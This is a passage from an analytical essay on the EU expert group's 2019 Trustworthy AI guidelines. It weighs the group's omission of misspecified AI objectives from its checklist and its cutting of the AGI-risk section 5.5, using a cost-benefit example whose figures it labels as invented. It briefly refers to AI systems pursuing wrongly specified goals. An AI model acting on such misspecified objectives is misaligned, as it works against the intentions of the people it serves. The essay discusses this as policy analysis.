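But customers will not punish a media website for rewarding engagement, since that objective keeps them watching. The group's comparison between songs and medical treatment could make matters worse, because it encourages firms to judge each recommendation separately, as low-stakes, when the same technique chooses political videos for a whole population. The defence is therefore right that the existing provisions covered much of the problem in ordinary products, but they missed the part that commercial pressure was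 also likely to miss.

### Revision and the first list as a template

The AI HLEG called the draft a "living document" that would need regular updates as the technology changed. The law firm Freshfields reported in *Building trustworthy AI* that the group would review the assessment list in early 2020 and that the Commission had asked it for separate recommendations to regulators on mid- to long-term challenges. A member who gave up on a passage in April 2019 could therefore expect to raise it again within months.

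That expectation was reasonable but turned out too hopeful. The group revised its questions in 2020 but kept the seven headings, and then its mandate ended. The European Commission describes the 33 policy recommendations as steps towards sustainability, growth, competitiveness and inclusion, which does not suggest that they cover long-term risk.

The opposing argument is that the first list in a field tends to become the template for later ones, including laws. During the consultation, the Center for Data Innovation warned that voluntary guidelines could become "backdoor regulation". *European Commission Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons and dated four days after the Guidelines, suggested that they might serve as a template elsewhere. The members do have some excuse. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary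 on the AI Act, recalls that the Commission was not planning new regulation when it set up the group, and that the group's work helped to change that. In the summer of 2018, members could honestly think they were writing advice. By the following April this was harder to believe, and the group's headings did end up shaping the Act's rules for high-risk products.

At least one member, Metzinger, saw the danger. Haggstrom quotes his April 2019 newspaper article, which warned that the "window of opportunity" for at least partly controlling the future of AI would close within a few years. Metzinger had also argued, in *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, that institutions like the EU react too slowly to new technological risks, which is a reason to doubt any promise of later revision. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a similar argument by Stix and Maas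 about AI policy in general: the field was still flexible in how it framed problems, but would probably become less so as framings and agendas became "locked in".

David Collingridge gave the standard account of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, the technology is so entrenched that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the British royal commission on motor cars in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. The commission could have done a great deal about traffic deaths and city planning then if it had known to worry about them.

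Collingridge's dilemma partly supports both sides. Defenders of the Guidelines can say that the drafters were in the position of the royal commission, and critics can say that they should have acted while change was easy. Collingridge advised people who lack knowledge to prefer decisions they can easily correct. On that advice, a binding alignment standard would have been a bad idea in 2019, because firms would have organised their work around a poor test and resisted replacing it. An alignment question in the assessment list would have been very easy to correct. The list was voluntary, organisations were about to try it out for six months, and the group could have deleted any question that failed.

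The dilemma also applies only where people don't yet know about the harm, but by 2016 researchers had described wrong objectives in plain language, with the example of a cleaning robot. **Leaving misspecified objectives out of the checklist was therefore a mistake by the standards of April 2019.** It was understandable, because the members had little time and nobody outside the group is known to have pointed it out. But limited attention, the lack of tests, the existing safety provisions and the prospect of revision don't justify it.

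### Section 5.5 and a worked example

The group itself made the best argument for keeping section 5.5, which was that even very improbable scenarios deserve attention if they could cause enough harm. Most safety rules follow the same logic. The law requires fire exits, for example, even though few buildings ever catch fire. Supporters could add that the passage was already written, so keeping it would take no extra work.

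But keeping the passage may have had a serious drawback of another kind. If Klöver and Fanta are right that two members threatened to withdraw, it put agreement on the whole document at some risk. The short calculation that follows is meant only to show which assumptions decide how much that risk matters. **All the numbers in it are invented.**

Let the Guidelines as a whole be worth 1,000 points to society. An addition to them is worth making if

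*p* × *H* × *r* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the problem occurs, *H* is the harm it would do in points, *r* is the share of that harm the addition would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the addition.

| Addition | *p* | *H* | *r* | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question on written goals | 20% | 500 | 5% | 5 | 1, for firms' time |
| A heading for alignment | 20% | 500 | 6% | 6 | 11, for firms' time and a 1% loss in the value of the rest |
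| Section 5.5 in full | 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 20, for a 2% chance of losing the whole agreement |

With these figures, the question is worth adding, but the heading and the full section 5.5 are not. The result for the heading depends on how much an unmeetable requirement would weaken the others. If the loss were 0.1% instead of 1%, the heading would do exactly as well as the question. The question depends less on the exact figures and would still be worth adding if the chance of the problem were 5% instead of 20%. If a member had objected strongly to the question, its supporters could have withdrawn it.

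The row for section 5.5 is the most surprising, because the probability of catastrophe hardly matters. Even if the catastrophe were certain, the gain would be 10 points and the cost 20. The members argued until the last hour about whether AGI was realistic, but in this example the answer could not have settled whether to keep the passage. Three other assumptions could:

- **How much a passage in a voluntary guideline would help.** Keeping it becomes worthwhile if it prevents more than 0.2% of the harm, 200 times the figure in the table.
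- **How likely the agreement was to collapse.** If the threats were a bluff and the true risk was below 0.01%, the group should have kept the passage.
- **How bad the catastrophe would be.** If the harm is a thousand times greater, the gain rises to 100 points and the passage should stay.

The last of these is a good reason to distrust such calculations. Nobody can measure the harm of an AGI catastrophe to within a factor of a thousand, so anyone can get the answer they want by choosing a large enough number. AlgorithmWatch CH's *AGI and longtermist abstractions* makes this objection to arguments about AGI in general, saying that apparent mathematical rigour hides how little people know and that hypothetical numbers draw attention to imagined catastrophes. The objection is sound for section 5.5, but it has little force against the question on written goals, where the harms are of a familiar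 size and matter even without a very large number.

The example also shows a limit of the argument from low probability and high harm. Even a slim chance of a bad enough catastrophe justifies effort, but only effort that might make a difference. A footnote about self-improving machines would have made very little difference. Research might have made much more, and the draft's call for investment in reducing the uncertainty was probably the most valuable sentence in the section. A member who thought AGI impossible could have accepted that call, since research might have proved that member right. Yet the group replaced it with a call for regular assessments, which required no investment.

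**Cutting section 5.5 was defensible as a compromise, but the group cut the wrong parts.** A chair choosing between a few lines on AGI and the signatures of two prominent ethicists could reasonably give up the lines. The members who reportedly forced that choice are harder to defend, since they could have accepted the draft's note that members disagreed, or written a dissenting opinion. Without the explanations that the group cut, anyone carrying out the regular assessments would have had a list of alarming terms and little idea what to look for.

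### What members have said since

Metzinger has been the most outspoken critic. In the article that Haggstrom quotes, he complained that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been "destroyed", along with the concrete applications and case studies. A year later, he and Mark Coeckelbergh wrote in Tagesspiegel Background that the Commission had not listened to its own expert group when drafting its White Paper, and that many members were disappointed.

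By 2021 his emphasis had changed. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview in the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger called his time in the group disappointing and blamed business representatives for stifling more serious ethical proposals. His examples were a plan for a professorship in the applied ethics of AI at every European university, and the exclusion of autonomous weapons from the draft AI Act. He did grant that industry had one good argument, that strict standards might drive innovative research to countries with lower ones. He did not mention AGI or the lost section 5.5. He had been the section's main defender, so its loss may have seemed less important to him two years later, although the interviewer's questions may also have shaped what he talked about.

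Members' public activity since ChatGPT gives only indirect evidence. Jaan Tallinn signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but he had worried about such systems long before he joined the group. By contrast, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that Dignum had founded with two fellow members, advised the Commission on general-purpose models in September 2024, and its *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024) starts from the Expert Group's idea of trustworthy AI. This suggests that ALLAI's founders still thought the 2019 framework a sound basis for systems its drafters did not have in mind.

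Neither Dignum nor Floridi seems to have said publicly since then whether they still object to the passage. No other member seems to have explained why a group that discussed machines losing their values never asked about the values engineers were already writing into products.
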